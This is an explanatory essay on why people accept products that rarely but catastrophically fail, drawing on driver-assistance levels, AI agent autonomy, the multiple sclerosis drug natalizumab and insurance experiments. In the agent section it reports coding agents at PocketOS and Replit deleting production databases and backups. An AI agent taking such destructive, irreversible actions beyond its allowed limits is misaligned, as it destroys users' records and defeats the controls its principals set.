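# Why people buy tools that rarely fail but fail badly, and what this means for AI agents

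## The choice to buy a tool that can fail disastrously

Many ordinary products work well almost every time but in rare cases do severe harm. A medicine can cause a fatal reaction, and a car that steers itself can drive under a truck. People buy such products anyway, often with a warning on the label, and they now do the same with AI agents, software that can finish hours of office work unattended but can also erase a company's records. The two main explanations are that buyers misjudge rare failures, and would choose differently if they saw the odds clearly, or that they see the odds well enough and reasonably accept the risk of a disaster that will probably never happen in exchange for a daily benefit. Which explanation is right matters beyond the individual buyer, because customers who misjudge a danger will not pay a seller to reduce it.

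A catastrophic failure, such as a death, a destroyed database or an emptied account, causes a loss that is very large compared with the benefit of one use. The failure rate, p, is the probability that one use (a trip, a dose, a task) ends in a catastrophic failure. If an agent writes slightly wrong code and its user loses an afternoon, the failure is not catastrophic, so p does not include everyday errors like this.

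### A car and a software agent

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported on a Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old, who must watch the road under the company's own fine print. Osmonbekov pointed out that the drivers who most need such help may be the least able to supervise it. TechSpot reported in *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) that the system remains at Level 2 of automation, so the driver is responsible at all times.

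The numbering comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels. At Level 0, the car may warn the driver or brake in an emergency, but it does not drive. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, but the human still has to watch the road. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes this as "You drive, you monitor". A Level 3 system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited area, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere. Driver assistance here means Level 2. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027,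 but only in cars that owners add to its small taxi fleet.

SAE International defines the human's role by the design of the driving system, regardless of what the person is doing. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, so the buyer of a Level 2 system formally takes on the job of catching its errors.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by acting in software or in the world, with little or no approval of each step, though the definition isn't settled. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", alongside a definition from Anthropic that stresses a language model's control over its own process and tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term "agentic AI" for several agents that work together over longer periods.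 Action is the important element for the buyer's risk. A chatbot that suggests a command for deleting old files leaves the user to run it, whereas an agent runs the command itself. The founder of the software company PocketOS said that a coding agent deleted the company's whole production database (the live records) and the backups in nine seconds (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*).

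Researchers also grade AI agents by level of autonomy, though there is no agreed standard. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by who controls what. With a multi-step agent, people decide which functions exist, and the system picks which to run, when and how. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people grow as users give up more control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's role, much as the driving standard does, and treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from capability, since developers can use the same model to build an agent that consults its user at every step or one that never does.

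### Three senses of "knowingly"

Someone who buys such a tool "knowingly" may know that the failure can happen (awareness) and may also know roughly how often it happens. That knowledge may or may not affect the choice. Researchers often blur these distinctions. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review of work on food safety, found that the few articles that define public awareness seem to confuse it with knowledge.

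Most of the evidence about risky products shows only that people knew of the risk, and some of it doesn't show even that. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, reports that 48% of drivers who considered the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, though Tesla's manual said otherwise. These drivers were given only the name, so the figure shows how little a name conveys, but not what owners believed after reading the manual.

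The best-known evidence on AI agents is of the same kind. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company with an interest in the subject. About 68% used an agent at least weekly for a personal task, and 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details for a purchase they had requested. At least 18% were therefore in both groups, though they may well use agents for things other than shopping. Their discomfort shows that they think something could go wrong, but not whether they expect it to happen once in a hundred purchases or once in a million.

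Software developers show a similar mixture. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 of them in 2025 and found that use of AI tools was rising while trust in them fell (*Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025). According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% used or planned to use the tools, and 46% distrusted their accuracy, while 33% trusted it. These figures don't show that developers are accepting a known danger. The most common complaint was about the everyday error of output that is almost right, and a developer can distrust an agent's code without any view on how often it might wipe a disk. The sample is also not random, because frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data notes.

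Fischhoff and Merz argue in *The Inconvenient Public*, a paper on product liability, that people need a quantitative understanding of a product's risks before they can give informed consent to bearing them. The Minnesota Supreme Court set a similar requirement in *Wegscheider v. Plastics, Inc.* (1980), holding that knowing of a particular danger and appreciating its magnitude are "independent and essential elements" of assuming a risk. A truck driver had fallen from a tanker when the rope he was pulling broke, probably because a jagged edge cut it. He had loaded 300 to 400 tankers without an accident. A jury found that he had assumed the risk, and the trial court denied him damages. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because he knew at most that his position on the tanker was generally dangerous.

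Even a buyer who has lived through a disastrous failure may know only that it can happen, because one failure is little evidence of how often it happens. After Replit's coding agent deleted his production data, the investor Jason Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that apps made this way "will get there" but were not there yet.

Numbers do not always help people understand risk, either. In *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information*, a woman with a 23% risk could not recall whether that figure was her risk or her body mass index, and another restated 5% as "something like 5 out of 7". Many of the patients with high blood pressure in *‘People like you?’* did not see themselves in the population that the figures described. Both studies rely on what participants said in their own words, so they show that such confusion occurs but not how common it is. People's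 beliefs about risk are also hard to measure. Fischhoff and Merz cite work in which two formally equivalent ways of asking about a risk gave estimates several orders of magnitude apart, so the same public could look reckless or timid depending on how a study asked the question.

Whether knowledge of the risk affects the choice seems to depend on the hazard. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Risk Perceptions* (Weinstein, 2003) describes two studies with different results. In the first, Weinstein and his colleagues interviewed residents of three communities after severe tornadoes, then recorded who stored water, picked a safe place in the house or made a family plan. Preoccupation, meaning how often and how easily tornadoes came to mind, predicted who prepared, with an odds ratio of 2.09 at first and 1.49 over the next fifteen months, where 1 would mean no relation. How likely people thought another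 tornado was did not predict preparation in either period. In the second study, of 745 people and a new vaccine against Lyme disease, those who thought they were likely to catch the disease without the vaccine were about five times more likely to get vaccinated than those who thought infection unlikely. This crude choice between "likely" and "unlikely" predicted vaccination better than a scale of percentages.

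Knowing the exact odds doesn't determine which option people will choose. Fischhoff and Merz report that most people prefer a 25% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $50, yet most of the same people would pay a $50 insurance premium to avoid that gamble. The probabilities and amounts are the same in both choices, but the $50 loss is described as an insurance premium in the second. Psychologists use the term "decision weight" for how much a possible outcome influences a choice, which may be more or less than the outcome's probability.

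### When use pays

A purchase made with awareness alone fits either explanation, misjudgement or reasonable trade. Telling them apart takes a standard for when the trade is worth making. For a user who cares only about averages, use is worthwhile when

b > p × s × L

where b is the benefit of one use after its price, p is the failure rate, L is the total loss from a catastrophic failure, and s is the share of that loss that the user bears. The right-hand side is the user's average loss per use.

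Suppose a tool saves $5 per task and fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks. If a failure destroys $20,000 and the user bears all of it, the average cost is $20,000 ÷ 10,000, or $2 per task, and the user comes out $3 ahead. A larger loss, or a smaller share of it, changes the result:

| Total loss | User's share | Average cost to user, per task | Net gain to user | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
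| $20,000 | all | $2 | $3 | $3 |
| $100,000 | all | $10 | −$5 | −$5 |
| $100,000 | one fifth | $2 | $3 | −$5 |

The user in the last row is right that the tool is worthwhile for them, because the other $8 of loss per task falls on somebody else, perhaps the customers whose records disappear. Economists call a loss an externality when it falls on someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller.

A user who bears the whole $100,000 but believes that the tool fails once in 50,000 tasks will also calculate an average cost of $2, and will keep using a tool that loses $5 a task. This is underweighting, which means choosing as if a rare event were less likely than it is. From sales figures alone, we cannot tell this mistaken user from the one who has a good bargain or the one who has passed most of the risk to other people.

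American tort law has a similar rule, expressed in words. The *Restatement Second of Torts 496A Assumption of Risk* describes a person who keeps working with a machine despite a known danger. This decision may be entirely reasonable, because the risk is small compared with the usefulness of the work. Whether or not it is reasonable, a worker who accepts the risk this way cannot later recover damages.

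### The alternative, and ruin

The example so far assumes that without the tool nothing goes wrong. That is rarely true. An employee who does the same job by hand will sometimes delete the wrong database too, and the fair comparison is between the tool's failure rate and the employee's. If q is the alternative's failure rate, b is the saving over that alternative, and the loss and the user's share are the same in both cases, the rule becomes

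b > (p − q) × s × L

Suppose a tool provides a $5 benefit per task but fails once in 10,000 tasks, and each failure causes a $100,000 loss that falls wholly on the user. If an employee doing the same work fails once in 20,000 tasks, the tool adds $5 of expected loss per task, so the user breaks even. If the employee also fails once in 10,000 tasks, the tool adds no risk and the user gains the full $5. The tool can also look worse when compared with a different alternative. Someone who compares an agent only with manual work may overlook a slower setting of the same agent that asks before it deletes anything.

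The alternative to driver assistance is the same person driving unaided, who also makes mistakes. NHTSA says these technologies could reduce human errors and the resulting crashes. The relevant comparison is between the unaided driver's failure rate and that of the car and driver together. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000, and the driver misses one such error in ten. Together they crash once in 10,000 trips. If the driver comes to miss half of the errors, the rate rises to one in 2,000 with no change in the software. A failure rate for the system alone, or with an attentive test driver, could therefore lead a buyer to greatly overestimate or underestimate the risk.

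The average loss per task also doesn't show the risk of ruin, a loss from which a person cannot recover. Someone who gives the tool ten tasks a day for 250 working days saves $12,500 in a year but has about a 22% chance of at least one catastrophic failure. A company with $1 million can absorb a $20,000 loss and keep using the tool. A freelancer with $21,000 would have $1,000 left and might have to close. A common model in economics treats equal percentage changes in wealth as equally important. On that model, the risk is as bad for the company as a certain cost of about $2.02 per task, barely above the average loss. For the freelancer, it is as bad as a certain cost of about $6.40 per task, which is more than the $5 the tool saves. The company should therefore use the tool and the freelancer should not, although both face the same odds and the same loss. But if an insurer covered the whole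 loss for $3 a task, the freelancer could use the tool and be certain of saving $2 a task.

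## When people accept a small chance of disaster after weighing it

Medicine offers some of the best evidence that people can knowingly accept a small chance of disaster, because patients often hear about the danger before they agree to treatment. Natalizumab (brand name Tysabri) is a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system attacks the coating of nerves in the brain and spinal cord. In rare cases the drug leads to a brain infection that kills or disables the patient. Its manufacturer stopped selling it when the first cases were reported, and patients asked the FDA, the US drug regulator, to let them have it back.

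### Withdrawal and return

The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004 on one year of trial data. The drug cut relapses by about 68% relative to a placebo, a large effect compared with that of the two older treatments, according to *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* by Temple (2014), a senior FDA official.

In February 2005 the FDA received two reports of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) in patients on the drug. PML occurs when the JC virus, which most people carry without harm, multiplies in the brain and destroys the coating of its nerves. About 7,000 patients had received at least one dose by then. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, suspended sales and trials, and a review of the trial patients brought the total to three cases, two of them fatal, among about 3,000 people.

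An FDA advisory committee considered the drug's return in March 2006, when the estimated risk of PML was 1 in 1,000. BioWorld reported that nearly all the patients and relatives who spoke during three hours of public testimony pleaded for a chance to use the drug again. One of them, Barbara Crooks, a former medical technician who walked with two canes, told the committee that "life is all about trade-offs", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Takes Another Look at MS Drug* (2006).

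The family of Anita Smith, one of the patients who died, told the same committee that she should never have received the drug. Her MS was mild enough for her to climb stairs and carry laundry, and she had joined a trial partly because the medication was free. "We were never told Tysabri could result in Anita's death," her husband said in a statement. The FDA received its first reports of PML only at the end of her 37 doses, so Smith, unlike Crooks, could not weigh the risk.

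The committee voted unanimously to bring the drug back and 7 to 5 to allow it as a first treatment, according to FDAnews' *Panel Recommends Returning Tysabri to Market*. The FDA was stricter, and in June 2006 it allowed sales to resume mainly for patients who had done badly on other treatments. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency expected further deaths. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Each patient needed a brain scan before the first dose and check-ups at three months, six months and every six months after that.

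Many people took the drug on these terms. About 39,000 patients worldwide had received it by August 2008 (FDA, *Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri) Information*, 2008), and about 96,600 by January 2012 (FDA, 2012). Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri Presented at CMSC* (2024) gives US counts of 37,284 for 2009 and 116,752 for 2023. The article describes these as patients treated within each year, but they fit its PML rates only if they are running totals of everyone ever treated, so they don't show how many Americans take the drug now.

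### How the estimated risk changed

The patients who testified in 2006 had only a rough estimate of the risk. With three cases among 3,000 people, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. Few patients had taken the drug for more than two years, and the FDA said it did not know whether long treatment raised the risk. Later data showed that it does. By January 2012 there had been 201 cases, or about 2.1 per 1,000 patients. According to *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025), the worldwide rate was 3.43 per 1,000 in February 2024, while the US rate has stayed slightly above 2 per 1,000 since 2016. PML has also proved less deadly than doctors first feared. The paper cites survival rates of 70% or more, though survivors can have lasting disabilities.

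These averages combine patients with very different risks. In January 2012 the FDA cleared a blood test for antibodies to the JC virus, a sign of past infection. A patient without the antibodies has a PML risk of about 1 in 10,000. If a patient has them, laboratories can also measure their level, which is reported as an index. The Malta Medicines Authority's *Tysabri (Natalizumab) Healthcare Professional Guide* (2026) gives the following estimates of PML cases per 1,000 patients in each year of treatment, for patients who have never taken another drug that suppresses the immune system. The last row adds up the yearly figures.

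| Year of treatment | Index up to 0.9 | Index 0.9 to 1.5 | Index above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3 | 10 |
| All six years | 1.9 | 8.2 | 29.1 |

A patient with a high index who continues treatment for six years has nearly a 3% chance of PML, about fifteen times the chance for a patient with a low index.

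*Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus* reports only a modest fall in the PML rate after nearly four years of testing. That is a smaller fall than one might expect, given that 84% of PML cases in controlled studies arose in patients with an index above 1.5. But the rate also counted all the earlier cases, so it would have changed slowly even if every high-risk patient had stopped the drug at once. We can't tell from it how many of them knew their result and chose to stay on the drug.

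### Measuring the greatest risk people will accept

People who testify at a hearing are not a representative sample, so researchers use discrete-choice experiments to find out what patients more generally would accept. Each respondent sees a series of paired hypothetical treatments and picks one from each pair. For instance, treatment A might delay disability by five years but carry a 0.5% yearly chance of death, while treatment B delays it by three years with no such risk. Because the benefits and risks vary from pair to pair, researchers can work out from the choices how much risk people will accept for a given benefit.

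A simple model gives each treatment a score:

score = a × benefit − c × risk

The further A's score is above B's, the more likely a respondent is to choose A. The researchers find the values of a and c that best fit all the choices. The maximum acceptable risk is the added risk that exactly cancels a given improvement:

maximum acceptable risk = a × (gain in benefit) ÷ c

Suppose an extra year without disability adds 5 points to the score, and each 0.1 percentage point of yearly risk subtracts 2.5. Two extra years add 10 points, so the maximum acceptable risk is 0.4% a year.

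In one study, 651 people with MS would accept a 0.38% yearly risk of death or disability from PML for a treatment that cut relapses from four to one and delayed progression by five years instead of three. They would accept a 0.39% risk of fatal liver failure or a 0.48% risk of fatal leukaemia for the same benefits, so the type of risk made only a modest difference.

An annual risk of 0.38% is 3.8 cases per 1,000 patients. In the table above, patients with an index of up to 1.5 stay below that level for all six years, while those with a higher index exceed it in the fourth year. If natalizumab helps as much as the hypothetical treatment did, a typical respondent should be willing to start it whatever their test result, and should later stop only if their index is above 1.5.

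Doctors seem less willing than their patients to accept the risk. Heesen, Kleiter and colleagues (2010), in *Risk perception in natalizumab-treated multiple sclerosis patients and their neurologists*, gave the same leaflet about PML to 66 German neurologists and 69 patients, nearly all of whom were already on the drug. They then asked each person at what level of risk they would stop treatment. Nearly half of the neurologists (49%) would stop at a risk of 2 in 10,000 or lower, compared with 17% of the patients. Only 3% of the neurologists would accept a risk above 1 in 100, but 29% of the patients would.

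When asked to estimate the PML rate, 79% of the patients got it right, compared with 95% of the neurologists. The patients who got it wrong accepted about as much risk as the others, so confusion alone doesn't explain the patients' choices. However, the answer options jumped from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, so we don't know how many patients would have stopped at 1 in 1,000, roughly the real rate after two years of treatment.

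Heesen and colleagues also found that both groups overestimated the benefit, believing that the drug prevented progression in 50% of patients over two years, when the trial figure was 12%. A patient who understands the danger can still make a bad trade by expecting four times the benefit. Patients also rated their own risk of PML at 2.7 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.5 for natalizumab patients in general. Some of them may have been right, since half had received 23 infusions or fewer and the risk is lower in the first two years.

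### Whether people do what they say

*A survey of risk tolerance to multiple sclerosis therapies* (Fox, Cosenza and colleagues, 2016) used a different method and got a very different answer. It asked 3,719 people with MS about a drug that would halve relapses and reduce disability by 30%. The survey started with a 1 in 1,000 risk of PML, then raised or lowered it to find the highest risk each person would accept. The median was 1 in 1,000,000. A quarter would accept 1 in 5,000 or more, and at least a quarter would accept no risk at all.

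The median is 3,800 times lower than the 0.38% from the choice experiment. Some of the gap may come from the smaller benefit on offer, and some from differences between the respondents, since only about half of Fox's were taking a drug for MS. The question format probably matters too, because someone picking between two treatments may have no way to reject risk altogether, whereas Fox's respondents could say no. In a later choice experiment, *Patient centered decision making*, severe side effects influenced patients most, while the 651 patients in the earlier one cared most about delaying progression. With results this far apart, I would not treat either number as the risk that MS patients in general will accept.

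The National MS Society asked patients directly what risk of dying from PML within three years they would accept. Their answers were spread fairly evenly up to 100%, according to an extract that members of a patients' forum discussed under the title *Testimony by Dr John Richert*.

Patients' actual choices are better evidence. Tens of thousands of them took natalizumab after the warnings, at a risk of at least 1 in 10,000, so Fox's median cannot describe them. But taking the drug doesn't prove that they weighed the risk accurately. *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason for natalizumab discontinuation in patients with multiple sclerosis?* concludes that treatment decisions depended less on a patient's measured risk than researchers had expected, and more on the subjective views of patients and neurologists. *A systematic review to explore patients' MS knowledge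 and MS risk knowledge* covers one study in which 51.5% of patients underestimated the risk of PML after two years of treatment. Some patients may therefore have taken the drug believing the risk was smaller than it was.

People with a serious disease also have more to lose by refusing a risky product than ordinary customers do. Crooks could expect to lose more of her mobility without an effective drug, while someone who turns down a convenient product usually loses only the convenience. *Weighing Treatment Benefits Against Treatment Risks*, a survey of 357 people with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder that natalizumab also treats, found that those with a worse quality of life accepted more risk. So did those who worried little about side effects, which could mean either that they had accepted the danger or that they had not fully understood it.

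The alternatives also matter. In 2006 natalizumab had few rivals. Glenn and colleagues report that ocrelizumab, a newer drug, works about as well and has a far lower risk of PML. A patient with a high antibody index therefore has a weaker case for taking natalizumab today than Crooks had, even with the same attitude to risk.

### What ordinary people pay for safety

For people who are not ill, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that prevent, on average, one death among them. Most estimates come from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that each year one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers and pays $1,420 more. If 10,000 people take the riskier job, they receive an extra $14.2 million in total, and on average one more of them dies. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million, which is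 the current figure in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Economists also make estimates from car prices, by comparing models with different death rates after allowing for size, comfort and other features.

This gives a rough check on the two MS surveys. If we treat PML as always fatal, a 0.38% yearly risk is equivalent to a cost of about $54,000 a year, which is high but conceivable for someone who may lose the ability to walk. A risk of 1 in 1,000,000 is equivalent to about $14. Smith's previous treatment cost $1,000 a month, so it is hard to believe that patients value a drug that halves their relapses at $14. The median answer in Fox's survey looks more like a refusal to consider PML than a weighing of its risk.

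The method assumes, however, that workers and buyers know the risks. Researchers take death rates from official statistics, but workers can respond only to the rates they believe. Suppose workers want $1,420 to accept what they think is an extra risk of 1 in 10,000, and the true figure is 2 in 10,000. The researchers will calculate a value of $7.1 million, half of what these workers would demand if they knew the true risk, and will be unable to detect the mistake from the wage data. The same problem arises when car buyers do not know which model is safer. Wages and car prices can show that people give up money for safety, but not whether they judge rare dangers correctly, because the calculation assumes that they do.

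### What made an informed choice possible

Natalizumab patients had more help weighing the risk than most customers get. They could learn the estimated risk and, after 2012, an estimate for people with similar test results. The Malta Medicines Authority's *TYSABRI (natalizumab) Treatment Initiation Form* (2026) is a plain-language account of the risk that the patient and doctor both sign before treatment starts. They sign another before treatment continues beyond two years, when the risk increases. Customers who accept a product's terms only at purchase aren't asked to reconsider the risk later.

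The patients also needed a doctor's agreement. In a 2006 survey described by FDAnews, most MS patients said they would consult their physician before deciding. A doctor can turn away someone like Smith, whose disease was mild, but the neurologists in Heesen's study overestimated the benefit, as their patients did.

Compulsory monitoring improved the estimates over time. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a clinic with 100 patients has about a 90% chance of seeing no cases, so neither patients nor their doctors could have learned the rate from experience. The US programme enrolled every patient, so researchers knew both how many people had taken the drug and how many had fallen ill, and they needed both numbers to calculate a rate.

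PML also harms mainly the person who accepts the risk. Relatives suffer and insurers pay, but the patient does not pass PML on to strangers. The user's share of the loss in the break-even rule is therefore close to the whole, so a patient who judges the drug worthwhile has already counted most of the possible harm. If natalizumab had endangered other people, Crooks's willingness to take it would not have been enough to justify its use.

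## How people react to a small probability stated in numbers

Patients who went back to natalizumab in 2006 could weigh a stated PML risk of about 1 in 1,000. According to prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, people give a stated risk of that size too much weight. If so, they would turn down many products that fail rarely, even good ones. But in insurance experiments and the flood insurance market, only some people pay far more than the odds justify to avoid an unlikely loss, while others act as if it could not happen.

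### From a probability to a decision weight

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, set out the version of the theory that most researchers now use. In this version, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current position. A gain of x dollars is worth x^0.88, and a loss of x dollars counts as −2.25 × x^0.88, so a loss matters more than twice as much as an equal gain. People also replace each probability with a decision weight. For losses, the weight is

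w(p) = p^δ ÷ [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

where p is the stated probability and δ controls the distortion. If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If δ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less.

To estimate these numbers, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. A 1% chance of losing $400, for example, costs $4 on average, but the median student found it as bad as losing $14 for certain. The median δ for losses was 0.69, which gives these weights:

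| Stated probability of a loss | Decision weight | Weight ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0072% | 72 |

The tool in the earlier example saves $5 per task and destroys $20,000 once in 10,000 tasks, so it is worth using on average. In prospect theory, the $5 saving has a value of 5^0.88, or about 4.1. The $20,000 loss has a value of −2.25 × 20,000^0.88, or about −13,700, which becomes about −24 when multiplied by the decision weight of about 0.0017. The total is about −20, so the theory predicts that the user will refuse the tool unless it saves at least about $37 per task.

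This prediction applies the formula far outside the range of the data behind it. The smallest probability the students saw was 1%, a hundred times larger than 1 in 10,000, and Tversky and Kahneman say only that the formula fits well between 5% and 95%. They warn that very small probabilities may be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

The formula cannot explain why people neglect small probabilities, because the ratio of weight to probability keeps growing as the probability shrinks, as the table shows, and has no upper limit. *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (Al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2009) shows that people who followed such a formula would, unlike real people, insure fully against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even at an unfair price.

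### What people pay to avoid an unlikely loss

Turning down a useful but risky tool is like buying insurance, because in both cases a person gives up a small, certain amount to avoid a small chance of a large loss. Insurance experiments are therefore a good test of the theory's prediction.

The best-known experiments are in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977). In one, people imagined drawing a ball from each of several urns. One urn held 1 blue ball and 999 red ones, and drawing the blue ball meant losing 1,000 points. Another held 250 blue balls and 750 red ones, and drawing a blue ball meant losing only 4 points. Insurance cost 1 point for every urn, which equaled the average loss. According to economic theory, cautious people should care most about insuring against the 1,000-point loss, but the participants preferred to insure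 against the small, frequent losses.

The same researchers also had people run an imaginary farm and decide, among many other things, whether to insure it against five natural hazards. Each policy cost $500, just above the average loss of $495. The rarest hazard had a probability of 0.2% and would cost $247,500, enough to lose the farm. A typical player should have been willing to pay about $1,850 to avoid that risk, according to Tversky and Kahneman's formula, but only 33% of players bought the $500 policy.

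Other researchers have found the reverse. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, gave 118 students in Vienna a questionnaire that stated each risk as a number of losses per thousand, with insurance priced at the average loss. The Vienna students bought less insurance as losses became more frequent and smaller, while the farm players bought more:

| Probability of loss | Farm players who insured | Vienna students who preferred insurance |
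|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | 60% |
| 0.2% | 33% | – |
| 0.5% | – | 59% |
| 1% | 45% | 57% |
| 5% | 52% | 42% |
| 10% | 49% | 37% |
| 25% | 73% | 28% |

Theil compared four groups of students from different experiments and concluded that the 1977 urn result was an artefact of using urns and points, which are unlike real insurance. In *Insurance Purchase for Low-Probability Losses* (2008), Laury, McInnes and Swarthout tried to remove the flaws of earlier experiments. Their subjects also bought more insurance against the less likely losses.

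Theil's objection does not fully explain the farm game, which stated its losses in dollars. The farm players may have neglected the rare hazard because they had many other decisions to make, while the Vienna students had little else to think about. If so, the farm players' situation is closer to that of someone choosing a tool during a working day.

Whether people buy insurance also reveals little about how much a risk worries them. When insurance costs about as much as the average loss, even someone who has weighed the risk carefully could reasonably buy it or decline. Asking people how much they would pay is more informative. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), subjects bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the average loss except at 1%, where subjects split between bidding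 nothing and bidding much more than the average loss of 4 cents.

An average loss of four cents may be too small to think about, so the researchers raised the loss to $40, which made the average loss 40 cents. Bids split the same way, and McClelland and colleagues report that the split lasted through 50 rounds. An average bid would describe neither group. If half the subjects bid nothing and half bid $1.60, the average would be 80 cents, as if everyone had given the risk twice its proper weight.

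The split persists when the stakes are larger. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* by Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), many people would pay nothing to insure against a large, very unlikely loss, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers left the probability vague, fewer people offered nothing, and those who offered something offered more. Worry predicted what people would pay much better than their own estimates of the probability did.

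Some people fall between these extremes. In *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly told participants in an online experiment the probability of a hurricane and the losses it would cause. The choices of 63% were consistent with expected utility theory, the standard economic model, in which people weight outcomes by their actual probabilities. So a majority may weigh a rare risk sensibly when the odds are clear, although people's choices can fit the model even if they didn't do this calculation.

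Evidence from insurance customers also supports overweighting, at least for moderately small risks. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2012) studied how people chose their deductible, the part of a claim that the customer pays. Many customers paid extra for a low deductible, which the study found implied substantial overweighting of small probabilities. But a deductible applies to ordinary claims, which are much more common than disasters, so these choices are weak evidence of how people treat a risk of 1 in 10,000.

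### Treating a small risk as zero

The 1977 paper offers two explanations for why people don't insure against large, unlikely losses. One is that the pain of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself, so losing 1,000 points feels less than a thousand times as bad as losing one. The other is that people ignore any risk whose probability is below some personal threshold.

The bids of zero favour the threshold explanation, because people who bid zero seem to ignore the loss entirely. Someone who used the true probabilities but felt losses according to Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 would pay about 21 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40. That is less than the average loss of 40 cents, but more than zero.

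People who treat probabilities below a threshold as zero also ignore the size of the loss. If users treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per task as zero, a tool that saves $5 per task looks equally good to them whether a failure destroys $20,000 or $100,000. At $100,000, the expected loss is $10 per task, so they keep using a tool that costs them more than it saves on average. They would also pay nothing extra for a version that failed a tenth as often.

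Worried customers may not pay much more for a safer version either. When Schade and colleagues made a vaguely stated probability 1,000 times larger, the amount people would pay for insurance hardly changed. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) applies the title phrase both to people who panic about a remote danger and to people who dismiss it, because both groups have stopped considering how likely it is.

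Ignoring small risks can be sensible. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, argue that people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not live productively if they worried about every unlikely threat. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, argue that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time or money, so a rational person will not bother if the answer is unlikely to be worth it.

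People who rarely face a risk have a better excuse for not researching it. Suppose it takes two hours, worth $100, to find out how often a tool fails, and the average loss is $2 per task. Someone who uses the tool for 20 tasks a year loses an average of $40 a year, so the research would cost more than it could save that year. Someone who uses it for 2,500 tasks loses an average of $5,000 and has good reason to check. The effort of finding out the odds is also a weaker excuse in the laboratory, where researchers often stated them and some subjects still bid nothing.

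### Why homeowners go without flood insurance

People often go without flood insurance, even though their own homes are at stake. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports that sales did not pick up in the 1970s after the US government cut premiums by as much as 90%. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites a government estimate that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance.

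Price does not explain homeowners' decisions in the early years of the programme. With a 90% subsidy, a homeowner pays $10 for a policy that would normally cost $100. Even if half of the full price covered the insurer's costs and profit, the policy would pay out $50 on average for every $10 the homeowner spent.

When researchers interviewed homeowners in the 1970s, most expected no government aid after a disaster, and most seemed not to have considered how they would recover. Homeowners who have since seen the government pay for other disasters might now expect its help. After Hurricane Harvey, for example, it paid out more than $1.2 billion in housing assistance.

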